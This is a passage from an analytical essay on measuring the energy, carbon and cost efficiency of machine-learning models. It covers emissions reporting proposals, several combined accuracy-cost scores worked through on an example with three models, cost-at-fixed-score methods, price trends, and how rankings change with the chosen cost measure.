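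Google also has a commercial interest in this kind of reporting, since it rents out data centres and chips that compare well on energy and carbon. The 2021 paper predicts that competition on carbon could shift more work to the most efficient data centres and hardware. The 88-fold correction does not depend on that interest, because it is based on records of what Google ran.

### A model card and a compulsory total

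Hershcovich and colleagues thought existing tools had not caught on in natural-language processing and that authors needed something simpler. They proposed a "climate performance model card" that authors could fill in from limited information. The first five items form a minimum version. Their worked example is ClimateBert, a language model further trained on climate-related text.

| Item on the card | Entry for ClimateBert |
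|---|---|
| 1. Is the model publicly available? | Yes |
| 2. Time to train the final model | 8 hours |
| 3. Time for all experiments | 288 hours |
| 4. Power of the GPUs and CPU | 0.7 kW |
| 5. Location of the computations | Germany |
| 6. Carbon intensity of electricity there | 470 g/kWh |
| 7. Emissions from training the final model | 2.63 kg |
| 8. Emissions from all experiments | 94.75 kg |
| 9. Average emissions for processing one sample | 0.62 mg |
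| 10. Expected environmental benefit | Could help build other tools for analysing climate text |
| 11. Comments | Removing parts of the network could cut emissions |

The card has separate entries for the final run and for all experiments, which matters for ClimateBert because the experiments took 36 times as long as the final run. Item 9 gives emissions per sample, so readers can estimate when emissions from use will exceed those from development. ClimateBert emits 0.62 mg per sample and would have to process about 150 million samples to emit as much as the experiments did.

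Hershcovich and colleagues valued transparency over accuracy, and their example card shows why that can be sensible. The card gives the total power as 700 watts, but they list two GPUs at 230 watts each and 120 watts for everything else, which adds up to 580. At 580 watts, emissions from all experiments would fall to about 79 kg. A reader can find and correct the discrepancy because the card shows the inputs. The card's formula also omits data-centre overhead, which a reader could add in the same way.

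More recent proposals would make reporting compulsory. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), which covers research on AI in education, suggests that conferences could require sustainability figures as a condition of submission, as they already require anonymity. In *Beyond State-of-the-Art*, McGinness, Pagendam and Offner (2026) proposed that every submission state the total mass of carbon dioxide that its methods and experiments emitted. They compared such reporting to keeping a food diary, which can lead people to eat better, and printed their own total, 2.49 kg, beneath the abstract. The paper also includes a score for training efficiency and a rule for choosing the smallest adequate model.

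Many researchers now send their text to a company's model and have no access to the hardware, so they can't measure the energy it uses. McGinness and colleagues suggest estimating the carbon instead. They count 2 operations per active parameter for each input or output token, and assume that a leading model has 50 billion active parameters, based on an open model with similar scores. They then convert operations to carbon at a fixed rate of 5.67 × 10⁻²⁰ kg per operation. For the 210 billion tokens that one OpenAI engineer reportedly processed in a week, this gives about 1,200 kg.

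McGinness and colleagues offer this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It uses the same carbon figure for every operation, whatever the chip or the grid, so it is also just an operation count in different units. If a rule required a carbon total, some authors would report measurements and others would report converted operation counts, and readers could not compare the two unless authors said which method they had used.

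A carbon total reported without its inputs also leaves the energy use unclear. At the American average that McGinness and colleagues use, 2.49 kg of emissions corresponds to about 6.5 kWh, but on Quebec's grid, at about 30 g/kWh, it would be 83 kWh. The model card avoids this ambiguity with fields for time, power and location.

A uniform requirement would also apply to papers with trivial emissions. *Position* (2026), a paper on the cumulative footprint of open-source models, recommends that conferences expect more detail from resource-intensive submissions than from lightweight ones. It also argues that imperfect estimates are better than none.

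### When the grid gets the credit

Carbon emissions depend on where and when a job runs, so a laboratory can report a low figure because of its grid rather than its method. *BLOOM* compares two language models of similar size, BLOOM and OPT. Training BLOOM took 433 MWh and emitted 25 tonnes, while training OPT took 324 MWh and emitted 70 tonnes. BLOOM used more electricity but emitted about a third as much carbon because it ran on France's low-carbon grid.

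Patterson and colleagues reported that training Google's language model GLaM emitted about 14 times less carbon than training OpenAI's older GPT-3. GLaM used 2.8 times less energy, and its electricity was about 5 times cleaner, so most of the reduction came from the electricity supply. They also reported a 747-fold reduction over four years for models of equal quality. The newer model was 4.2 times faster to train, and better chips, a more efficient data centre and cleaner electricity accounted for the rest of the reduction.

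Those figures are fair evidence of how much a developer can cut emissions by choosing a site, but they are misleading about the model itself. They can also disadvantage researchers who cannot choose their site. McGinness and colleagues admit that judging research by its carbon emissions may be unfair to people who live in countries with dirtier grids or only have access to less efficient hardware.

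Henderson and colleagues compare energy, not carbon, on their leaderboard, and they advised repeating each experiment several times on comparable machines. They warned against using their tracker's carbon figures to compare models without correction, because the tracker sometimes uses live data from the grid. Anyone who wants to compare methods by carbon should apply one fixed carbon intensity to all of them.

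*LLaMA* takes this approach, using a single carbon intensity of 385 g/kWh. At that rate, BLOOM's 433 MWh would correspond to 167 tonnes and OPT's 324 MWh to 125. BLOOM, which used more energy, now has the higher emissions figure.

This reply works, but carbon calculated at a fixed intensity adds nothing to a comparison of energy. Readers still need actual carbon to work out what a project emitted, so authors have reason to report both energy and actual carbon, along with the intensity that connects them.

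Another problem with comparing energy, which Schwartz and colleagues raised in *Green AI*, is that electricity use depends on the chip. Running both methods on the same machine solves this for small experiments such as the Pong comparison, but it is impractical for the largest models. Training GPT-3 took the equivalent of 405 years on a single Nvidia V100 chip, and nobody is likely to repeat that run to compare it fairly with GLaM, which Google trained on its own newer chips.

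Advocates of energy and carbon reporting also disagree about whether reviewers should use the figures. Patterson's group wanted conferences to reward efficiency. Hershcovich and colleagues told readers not to judge research quality by the card, partly because the value of research may take years to emerge. Henderson and colleagues wanted impact statements only to raise awareness, but also suggested badges for papers whose researchers made a significant effort to reduce their impact, for instance by running a large job in a region with low-carbon electricity. Such a badge would openly reward the choice of site, which is less misleading than treating a low carbon figure as evidence of a better method.

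Some reviewers of *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* doubted that moving a job to a cleaner data centre reduces emissions, because they thought it would push other work into dirtier ones. The researchers replied that data centres have idle capacity and room to expand, and that grids often have surplus renewable power at certain hours. The benefit of moving a job therefore depends on whether the cleaner site has spare capacity and spare clean power.

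### Greenwashing and the impacts left out

Hershcovich and colleagues had a more basic worry that labels such as "Green AI" could be greenwashing, which includes calling a product green because of one favourable attribute while ignoring its other effects. An efficient model still uses electricity and causes emissions, so they asked authors not to present a relative improvement as an absolute one. If a new method halves the energy of a training run but researchers do three times as many runs, total energy use rises by half.

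*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* acknowledges in a footnote that cheaper training might lead more people to train models, but considers this a better risk than continuing with inefficient models. A year later, Patterson and colleagues predicted that the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink within the decade if everyone adopted good practices. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* states the opposite trend in its title. The footprints of individual runs have not all shrunk. Meta's location-based figure for pretraining the Llama 4 models, 1,999 tons, is more than three times the 552 tonnes that Patterson's group estimated for GPT-3.

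If most papers reported their measured energy use and carbon emissions, researchers could add up the figures, as Henderson and colleagues hoped, and see whether efficiency gains were outpacing growth. One paper's figures cannot show this because they cover only one project.

Clean-energy purchases can also make a project look greener than it is. Google matches its annual electricity use with renewable energy, and *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* says that this reduces the remaining carbon from its training to zero. Under that accounting, an efficient Google model and a wasteful one would have the same reported emissions. Henderson and colleagues left out such purchases because the contracts may pay for clean power that arrives years later, while the data centre uses power from the current grid.

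For its comparisons, Patterson's group deducted only clean electricity that Google had bought on the same grid for the same hour, rather than using the zero figure. This stricter method still lowered the carbon intensity of Google's Iowa data centre from 478 to 80 g/kWh. The group called the result "net" emissions in 2021, but in 2022 it included the same deduction in figures it called "gross". A reader who compares the two papers by these labels could be wrong by a factor of six.

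Compulsory reporting might make greenwashing worse. Hershcovich and colleagues warned that authors would have a reason to understate their emissions if they were rewarded for low figures that nobody checked.

Even an honestly reported figure usually covers only the electricity used for computing. *OLMo* lists what this omits: making, transporting and disposing of hardware and data centres, later use of the model, water consumption, mining, and any extra use that efficiency encourages. Henderson and colleagues left out manufacturing because it is hard to divide the impact of making a chip among all the experiments that later run on it. The omission could be large, since Patterson and colleagues thought that manufacturing computing equipment of all kinds was probably a bigger climate problem than the electricity used for machine learning.

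Some researchers have begun to fill these gaps. In 2025, Morrison and colleagues counted the emissions from manufacturing their hardware and the water their computing consumed. *Position* calls for estimates of water use as well as carbon in paper submissions. McGinness and colleagues would require only carbon for now, but acknowledge that water use and load on local power grids can seriously affect nearby communities.

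Travel can also cause more emissions than the computing behind a small paper. Henderson and colleagues cite an estimate of 801 kg of CO2-equivalent for one person's trip to a conference, about a hundred times what all the experiments in their own paper emitted.

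## The case for one score that combines accuracy and cost

Reporting a system's energy use or carbon emissions does not change its place on a leaderboard, because leaderboards rank systems by a single number. Some researchers therefore want that number to account for energy use or emissions too. Santosh, Baride and Rizk (2026), in *AI-CARE*, point out that tools such as experiment-impact-tracker provide raw measurements but no rule for weighing them against accuracy. They argue that ranking by accuracy alone favours larger models even when the gain is marginal.

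Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021) complained in *Towards Efficient NLP* that papers on efficient language models used different cost measures, and that many presented their results only as graphs, so later researchers had to estimate the values. Readers could hardly tell whether a new method was an improvement, or by how much.

Ranking models by accuracy alone implies an exchange rate between accuracy and energy, just as a combined score does, because it gives energy no value. The obvious objection to a combined score is that people disagree about what accuracy is worth, so we should work out the rate that each proposed formula implies. The example below uses three imaginary models.

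| Model | Accuracy | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.60 | 10 kWh |
| A | 0.90 | 100 kWh |
| C | 0.92 | 1,000 kWh |

Some of the formulas use training energy and others use the energy of running the model. To keep the example simple, C uses ten times as much of both as A, and A uses ten times as much of both as B.

### Accuracy per joule

The simplest combined score is a ratio. Mehlin, Schacht and Lanquillon (2023), in *Towards energy-efficient Deep Learning*, a survey of ways to save energy, credit this version to Hanafy and colleagues:

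accuracy per joule = accuracy ÷ energy per request

A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so the models rank in the same order in either unit. Per kilowatt-hour, B scores 0.06, A scores 0.009 and C scores 0.00092. B ranks first by a wide margin, although it gets four answers in ten wrong.

B scores higher because a model that uses twice as much energy must be twice as accurate to get the same ratio. A is 1.5 times as accurate as B, so it could use at most 15 kWh and still match B's ratio. Even a perfect model could not match B if it used more than 16.7 kWh. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, but energy can fall almost to zero, so the models that use the least energy have a large advantage. On a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of each answer, a program that always printed "yes" would have an accuracy of 0.5 and use almost no energy, and no useful model could beat its accuracy per joule.

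Mehlin and colleagues also describe a version, from Li and colleagues, that covers a model's whole life. It divides accuracy by

training energy + (number of uses × energy per use).

This version can give a better score to a model that takes more energy to train but less to run. Suppose one model takes 100 kWh to train and 1 watt-hour per request, while an equally accurate model takes 1,000 kWh to train and 0.1 watt-hours per request. After a million requests, each has used 1,100 kWh, and from then on the second model has the lower total. Authors who publish a model before anyone uses it would have to guess the number of requests, and the guess could decide the ranking.

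### A constant from the learning curve

McGinness and colleagues, who also proposed compulsory reporting of carbon totals, reject carbon per percentage point of accuracy as a measure because it is likely to favour under-trained models. Accuracy usually rises fastest early in training, so a team can improve its ratio by stopping training sooner.

They begin with an alternative from earlier work. It assumes that each unit of cost removes the same fraction of the remaining errors, which gives the learning curve

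accuracy = 1 − e^(−kt),

where t is the cost in FLOPs, joules or grams of carbon dioxide. A larger k means faster learning for the cost. Rearranging gives

k = −ln(1 − accuracy) ÷ t.

The first equation in their paper lacks the minus sign. Since 1 − accuracy is less than 1, its logarithm is negative, and without the minus sign the least efficient model would have the highest k.

If a model learns along this curve, stopping training early does not change its k. Suppose model A follows the curve with k = 0.023 per kWh. After 10 kWh its accuracy would be only 0.21, but its accuracy per kWh would be 0.021, more than double the 0.009 it has at the end of training.

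But B still has the highest k in the example, at 0.092, compared with 0.023 for A and 0.0025 for C. A scores lower than B because going from B to A multiplies −ln(1 − accuracy) by 2.5 but energy by 10.

McGinness and colleagues list three limits of the formula. It doesn't work at an accuracy of exactly 1. It probably still favours under-trained models if the highest achievable accuracy is well below 1. It also assumes an exponential curve, whereas researchers usually find that errors fall more slowly, as a power law.

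The point at which a team stops training can greatly affect k. Suppose a run's error rate halves with every tenfold increase in energy, from 0.4 at 10 kWh to 0.2 at 100 kWh and 0.1 at 1,000 kWh. Its k would be 0.092, 0.016 and 0.0023, respectively, so the same method would look 40 times more efficient if the team stopped at 10 kWh instead of 1,000 kWh.

To fix this, McGinness and colleagues recommend fitting a curve to the whole training record:

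accuracy = A_max × (1 − e^(−k(t − t₀)))

A_max is the accuracy the model would approach with unlimited training, and t₀ shifts the curve sideways, because real learning curves did not fit well when the researchers forced them through zero. A power law, A_max × (1 − αt^(−β)), matched most of their curves better. They still prefer k as the standard figure because it is a single number, while α and β are hard to compare between models, partly because the units of α depend on the value of β.

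The researchers tested the fits on small models for three tasks: classifying pictures of clothing, judging the sentiment of film reviews and making predictions from census data. On each task, training models with a higher k emitted less carbon dioxide. They take this as evidence that k works, but the evidence is weak because training a crude model briefly also emits little.

The fitted k also leaves out the accuracy the model eventually reaches. A method that quickly levels off at 0.60 can have a higher k than one that climbs slowly to 0.95, so readers need two numbers, k and A_max. They also cannot calculate k from a published accuracy and energy total, because the fit needs the learning curve.

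### Energy labels for models

Fischer, Jakobs and Morik (2023), in *Energy Efficiency Considerations for Popular AI Benchmarks*, borrowed from the European Union's energy labels for household appliances. They compare each model with a reference model on several measures, and calculate an index for each:

index = (model's value ÷ reference model's value)^σ

The exponent σ is +1 for measures where higher is better, such as accuracy, and −1 where lower is better, such as energy, so an index above 1 is always an improvement on the reference. With A as the reference, B has an accuracy index of 0.67 and an energy index of 10, and C has indices of 1.02 and 0.1, respectively.

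Each index then gets a grade from A to E. The overall label is the weighted median of these grades, which is the grade where the weights, added up from best grade to worst, reach half their total.

| Group | Measures and weights |
|---|---|
| Complexity | Parameters 0.4, file size 0.3, floating-point operations 0.3 |
| Quality | F1 score 0.5, top-1 accuracy 0.3, top-5 accuracy 0.2 |
| Resources | Power draw 0.6, running time 0.4 |

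The F1 score balances false alarms against missed cases. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses.

A median limits the influence of extreme values. On the Phoneme dataset, the most efficient method had only six parameters, which gave it a parameter index of 950. An average of the indices would have depended almost entirely on that figure.

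But complexity and resources together carry two thirds of the weight, so a model with an A on every measure of both gets an A overall, however poor its answers are. Fischer and colleagues found a result close to this when they ran ten simple methods on ten datasets. On LFW Pairs, a test of whether two photographs show the same person, the most efficient method earned an A with an F1 score of 52.9%, barely better than guessing.

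The index also depends on how one expresses quality. C is 2% better than A by accuracy but 25% better by error rate, which falls from 0.10 to 0.08. Both figures are correct, but they could lead to different grades.

Fischer and colleagues would let experts set the references, weights and grade boundaries for each application, as they do for appliances, and choose new references as technology improves. An A would then mean different things in different years, so the label would need to include the name of its reference model.

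### A weighted sum

Santosh and colleagues add accuracy and carbon together instead of dividing one by the other. Their AI-CARE tool first rescales both, so that the lowest value among the compared models becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The score is then

α × rescaled accuracy + (1 − α) × (1 − rescaled carbon).

The weight α is 0.5 unless the user changes it. The example can use energy in place of carbon, because multiplying every model's energy by the same carbon intensity doesn't change the rescaled values. Model A has a rescaled accuracy of (0.90 − 0.60) ÷ 0.32 = 0.94 and a rescaled energy of (100 − 10) ÷ 990 = 0.09, so its score is 0.92. Models B and C both score 0.50, because B has the lowest accuracy and energy and C has the highest.

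That ranking seems reasonable, but it depends on which models are compared. Without B, model A is less accurate than C but uses less energy, so the two tie at 0.50. With equal weights, any two models compared on their own tie if one is more accurate and the other uses less energy.

Adding a bad model can change the winner. Suppose someone enters a model D, with an accuracy of 0.93 and an energy use of 100,000 kWh. The other three models' energy use is close to zero compared with D's, so accuracy determines their order. C now scores 0.98 and A scores 0.95. Neither model has changed, but one percentage point of accuracy now offsets about 3,000 kWh in the score, up from about 31 kWh.

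The tool's score therefore cannot be used for a lasting leaderboard unless someone fixes the minimum and maximum of each scale in advance. Santosh and colleagues offer the score for cases that require a single ranking, and they also plot accuracy against carbon. In their tests on five image datasets, small networks scored best on the easy datasets, where larger ones gained little accuracy.

### Distance from a baseline curve

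Liu and colleagues compare a method's performance with what a standard method would achieve using the same number of operations, so they do not have to decide how many operations a gain in accuracy is worth. Their benchmark, ELUE, covers six datasets of language tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The standard method is ElasticBERT, a version of BERT that they trained to give usable answers after any of its 12 layers. Stopping after fewer layers saves operations but usually lowers accuracy.

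Running ElasticBERT at all 12 depths gives 12 points, and joining them produces a baseline curve of performance against FLOPs. A new method can also have several points, since some models stop early on easy inputs and let users decide how readily. The ELUE score is the average height of those points above the curve:

ELUE score = (1/n) × Σ [pᵢ − p_baseline(fᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is the method's performance at its i-th point, fᵢ is the number of FLOPs it uses there, and n is the number of points. Liu and colleagues calculate this for each of the six datasets and average the results.

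Suppose a baseline method reaches an accuracy of 0.65 at 10 kWh, 0.86 at 100 kWh and 0.93 at 1,000 kWh. Model B is then 0.05 below the baseline's curve, A is 0.04 above it and C is 0.01 below it, so only A improves on the baseline. Adding or removing other models does not change this result, but it can change the result of the weighted sum.

The score depends on the choice of baseline. Liu and colleagues thought that many papers had used baselines that were too easy to beat, often the first few layers of an existing model, and they built ElasticBERT partly to provide a stronger one. If a better baseline reached 0.92 at 100 kWh, model A would fall below the curve. Scores are therefore comparable over time only if the baseline stays fixed, but an old baseline eventually becomes too easy to beat.

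Averaging also lets developers raise a method's score by leaving out its weaker results. A method that differs from the curve by 0.04, 0.03 and −0.01 at three points scores 0.02, but it would score 0.035 without the last point. A leaderboard can prevent this by requiring results over a set range of costs.

ELUE also has a simpler way to compare models of similar size. It ranks them by average performance in separate tracks for models with fewer than 40, 55, 70 and 110 million parameters.

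### The smallest model that achieves the job

McGinness and colleagues' other proposal is a rule for choosing a model, which they hope will become as sought-after a title as "state of the art". They call the winner the "Smallest Model that Achieves the Job". The rule starts with the most accurate model and treats another as acceptable if

best accuracy − its accuracy ≤ √(uncertainty of the best² + its own uncertainty²).

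The winner is the acceptable model that costs least to run. Users should not pay for a difference in accuracy that may be due to chance.

If each of the three models has an uncertainty of 0.015, the permitted gap is √(0.015² + 0.015²) = 0.021. C is the most accurate. A is 0.02 behind C, which is within the permitted gap, but B is 0.32 behind and is ruled out. A costs less than C, so A wins.

McGinness and colleagues used the rule in their own research. They needed a language model to extract information from 5,285 conference papers, so they first tried eight models on 200 of them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did not differ significantly from the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they used the smaller model for the remaining papers.

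The result in the example is close. If the uncertainties were 0.014, the permitted gap would be 0.0198 and C would win, despite costing ten times as much. A's expected uncertainty on a test of 400 questions is about 0.015. A test of 4,000 questions would shrink the permitted gap to about 0.006, and C would win clearly. Small tests therefore favour cheap models, so a developer of cheap models would have a reason to prefer small tests.

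Authors also need to state which uncertainty they used. One option McGinness and colleagues suggest is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the test data. If someone took this to mean the spread of individual right and wrong answers, it would be about 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, and even B would then be acceptable and rank first.

The rule also doesn't limit how much energy a model can use to achieve a real improvement. If C scored 0.93 instead of 0.92, it would win even if it used a million kilowatt-hours. The formula compares every model with the best one available, although the rule's name implies that users decide what the job requires. A user who needs only 0.85 would do better to set that as the threshold and choose the model that meets it with the least energy.

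The table sets out the results for the three models.

| Method | B | A | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per kWh | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.0009 | B |
| Learning-curve constant k | 0.092 | 0.023 | 0.0025 | B |
| Weighted sum, α = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.50 | A |
| Distance from the baseline curve | −0.05 | +0.04 | −0.01 | A |
| Smallest adequate model | Not acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | A |

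### Scores that do not divide

The example so far has used accuracy, which has a meaningful zero. Other measures may not. In the OpenAI study *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) note that researchers also measure performance in BLEU, Elo and cross-entropy, and that gains on many of these scales are hard to interpret. Dividing such scores by energy can rank models in a meaningless order.

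Elo ratings most clearly show how a ratio of score to energy can depend on an arbitrary zero point. Suppose one chess program is rated 1200 and uses 10 joules per move, and another is rated 1300 and uses 11. The first has 120 points per joule and the second has about 118, so the first looks more efficient. If the rating list subtracted 1000 from every rating, the predicted results would stay the same, but the first program would have 20 points per joule and the second about 27, so the second would look more efficient.

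Converting the ratings into expected scores against a fixed opponent removes the arbitrary zero, but the ranking then depends on the opponent chosen. Against an opponent rated 1200, the two programs would score 0.50 and 0.64 per game, and the 1300-rated program would have the higher score per joule. Against an opponent rated 800, they would score 0.91 and 0.95, and the 1200-rated program would have the higher score per joule.

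Lower cross-entropy is better, so dividing it by energy would reward a model for using more energy. Multiplying the two gives a score where lower is better, because it falls when either cross-entropy or energy falls. A model with a cross-entropy of 2.0 after 100 kWh would score 200, and one with 1.8 after 120 kWh would score 216, so the first would rank higher. But the minimum possible cross-entropy is above zero. If it is 1.5, the models are 0.5 and 0.3 above it, and multiplying those gaps by energy gives 50 and 36, so the second ranks higher. Researchers can only estimate the minimum, and the ranking can depend on their estimate.

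BLEU has a zero, but the score depends on how the test is set up. The program's output has more chances to match if the tester supplies several human translations of each sentence instead of one. The rules for splitting text into words also affect the number of matches. Two papers could therefore report different BLEU per kilowatt-hour for the same translations and electricity use.

Equal gains in accuracy don't always represent equal progress. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, though both are gains of five points. The first removes nearly all the remaining errors, while the second removes fewer than half.

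*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study of the cost of running language models, handles this with the logit, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). On that scale the first gain is 6.3 and the second is 0.7. The logit is useful for fitting trends but unsuitable for a ratio with energy, because it is zero at a score of 50% and negative below that.

### The cost of reaching a fixed score

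Turning the question round avoids most of these problems. Instead of asking how much score a unit of energy buys, one can fix a score and ask how much it costs to reach:

efficiency gain = old method's cost to reach the score ÷ new method's cost to reach it

Compute, energy and carbon each have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one method needs half the operations of another. The score serves only as the target each method must reach. If someone subtracts 1000 from every Elo rating, the target also drops by 1000 and the comparison doesn't change. The method also works for cross-entropy without knowing the floor, and for BLEU if every model is evaluated on the same test set.

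Someone still has to choose the target, and the choice affects which of the three models comes out best. B uses the fewest resources to reach 0.60, A uses the fewest to reach 0.90, and only C reaches 0.92. But readers can see a target and disagree with it more easily than they can with an exchange rate inside a formula.

Hernandez and Brown measured progress in image classification by the compute needed to train a model to a fixed accuracy. Their target was AlexNet's 2012 result of 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. For each later design, they multiplied the FLOPs per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the data needed to reach the target. By 2019, the most efficient design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved every 16 months. They estimated that hardware improved 11-fold over the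 same period.

Their method also shows where a gain comes from. The best design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as many operations per pass. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, needed 11 times fewer passes but more than twice as many operations per pass, for a 4.3-fold gain overall.

The 44-fold figure is sensitive to small choices about the accuracy target and how the models are trained. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data and gained only 0.3 points in the rest. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the model, and the researchers found that changing how it fell during training often improved the measured efficiency of the newer designs by two to four times, with little effect on their final accuracy. Because accuracy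 rises slowly near the end of training, a slightly different target can require far more or far less training.

The pace also varies by task and study. VentureBeat (2020), covering the study, reported that Google's Transformer needed 61 times less compute to surpass a translation system from three years before. AlphaZero needed 8 times less to match its predecessor at Go after one year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a later estimate for image classification, with compute requirements halving every nine months. At that pace, they would fall about 650-fold over seven years.

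OpenAI planned to keep tracking the most efficient models on image classification and translation, so that researchers could get credit for efficiency as well as for record scores. However, a fixed target cannot measure the progress made when a model does something no earlier model could do with any amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown thought that new capabilities probably accounted for more progress than efficiency gains did.

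### Compute multipliers

AI developers now often describe efficiency gains as compute multipliers. The blog post *Compute Multipliers* defines one as a discovery that reduces the compute needed to reach a given test loss (usually cross-entropy on text the model has not seen) at every model size. A 20% improvement in efficiency is then like having 20% more GPUs. It may be slightly better, because GPUs lose time communicating with one another, so a cluster that is 20% larger might be only 18% faster.

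The multiplier can be calculated from a baseline curve. ELUE measures how far a model is above the curve, in accuracy, while the multiplier measures its horizontal distance from the curve, in cost. In the example, the baseline reaches 0.86 at 100 kWh and 0.93 at 1,000. If accuracy rises evenly with each doubling of energy between those points, the baseline needs about 370 kWh to reach model A's accuracy of 0.90. A used 100 kWh, so its multiplier is 3.7. The baseline would need about 720 kWh to reach C's accuracy, and C used 1,000, so C's multiplier is 0.72 and it is less efficient than the baseline. Calculating B's multiplier would require guessing how the curve extends below 10 kWh.

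The sideways measurement is easier to interpret. Being 0.04 above the curve may be a large or small achievement, depending on how steep the curve is there, while a multiplier of 3.7 always means the same proportional saving. The sideways measurement becomes unreliable where the curve is nearly flat, because a small error in accuracy there corresponds to a large difference in cost.

*Compute Multipliers* argues that everyone who proposes a new architecture, dataset or training method should test it against the old one using the same amount of compute, because almost any method can reach a record score with enough compute. The post predicts that if everyone did this, researchers would publish far fewer papers, since most ideas would turn out not to help.

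The largest gains may never appear in papers. The post estimates that a 5% multiplier is worth $5 million to a company with 4,000 GPUs at $25,000 each, and reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers such discoveries among the company's most valuable secrets.

### When the cost is a price

Outsiders can see what a company charges for its model but can't count the operations inside it, so the largest recent studies of cost at a fixed score measure that cost in money. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

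Their main example is the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 reached that score at 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it at 0.04 cents a question.

The price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may be able to charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early decline comes from shrinking profit margins, which save no electricity.

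Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, because a reasoning model can charge less per token and still cost more per answer. They then fitted

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time.

The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price at a constant score. For the models offering the best value, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year between April 2024 and November 2025.

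They looked only at open-weight models to remove the effect of profit margins. Any company can download these models and sell access to them, so competition keeps prices close to costs. They also divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining change was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites their estimate for GPQA Diamond as 3.22-fold, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

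*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives another reason prices overstate efficiency. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training, for instance by training a small model on far more data or training it to imitate a large one. Making inference ten times cheaper this way can take 10 to 100 times as much training compute, so total energy use may rise even as the price per answer falls.

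Research has not necessarily become cheaper just because a given score costs less to reach. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on these benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, as models grew and reasoned at greater length. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a fixed cost improved only about half as fast as scores overall. They recommend that evaluators publish the cost of each benchmark run, so that readers can tell whether a higher score came from a better method or a bigger budget.

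The choice of statistical method can matter even more than the choice of data. The blog post *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every…* fitted lines to the same coding results in three ways and found that the cost at a fixed score halved every 2.43, 1.41 or 1.03 months, depending on the method. Over a year, those rates would reduce the cost by a factor of 31, 360 or 3,200.

Cost and computation also fell at different rates in older studies. For a more demanding ImageNet target than AlexNet's, Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold reduction in FLOPs, while entrants in the DAWNBench contest had cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The fall in cost also reflected better chips, lower cloud prices and fuller use of each chip. Hernandez and Brown accepted that organisations ultimately care about dollars, but used FLOPs to isolate the contribution of algorithms.

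Prices became even harder to interpret in 2026. In *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, Roytburg (2026) reported in September that the effective price firms paid for tokens had fallen 41% since March. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) attributed the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. GPU rental prices rose over the same year. Researchers running the same computation could therefore report a falling cost if they paid by the token and a rising cost if they rented GPUs.

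## The case for reporting several cost measures

The choice of cost measure can determine which system appears most efficient. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) argued that no single measure is safe to use alone. Papers often call a model efficient because it has few parameters or needs few operations, and readers tend to assume that it is also fast. The researchers tested this assumption on several kinds of neural network and found that the ranking often changed with the measure.

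### How a model's design changes its ranking

One experiment used Vision Transformers, which classify a picture by cutting it into patches and processing the patches much as a language model processes words. The researchers enlarged a small model, making some versions deeper by adding layers and others wider by enlarging the layers. Two of the resulting models were almost equal on the usual cost measures.

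| | Deep model, 48 layers | Wide model, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 93 million | 102 million |
| Operations per image | 4.43 billion | 4.44 billion |
| Time per image | 0.64 milliseconds | 0.35 milliseconds |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 61.8% | 58.3% |

The deep model is better when measured by parameters or operations, because it is 3.5 points more accurate without using more of either. However, it takes 83% longer per image because a chip can do much of the work within a layer simultaneously but has to finish one layer before starting the next.

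Comparing the models at equal speed reverses the result. A 24-layer version took 0.32 milliseconds and reached 55.7%, and a 32-layer version took 0.43 milliseconds and reached 58.8%. By linear interpolation, a deep model would reach about 56.5% at 0.35 milliseconds, nearly two points below the wide model.

The Universal Transformer, a language model, reuses one set of parameters at every layer. It performs well for its number of parameters but poorly for its number of operations, because each reuse takes as much calculation as a new layer would. Sharing parameters saves memory when the model runs, but much less during training, when the software still has to store every layer's intermediate results.

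Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, have the opposite profile. Dehghani and colleagues found that one of them, the Switch Transformer, performed much worse than an ordinary Transformer with the same number of parameters, but much better than one with the same number of operations or the same speed.

A model's parameter count can rise even as its operations and running time fall. Enlarging the patches in a Vision Transformer from 8 to 64 pixels across gave the model far fewer patches to process. Its operations fell 84-fold and its time per image 65-fold, but its parameters rose by 10% because the part that takes in each patch had to be larger.

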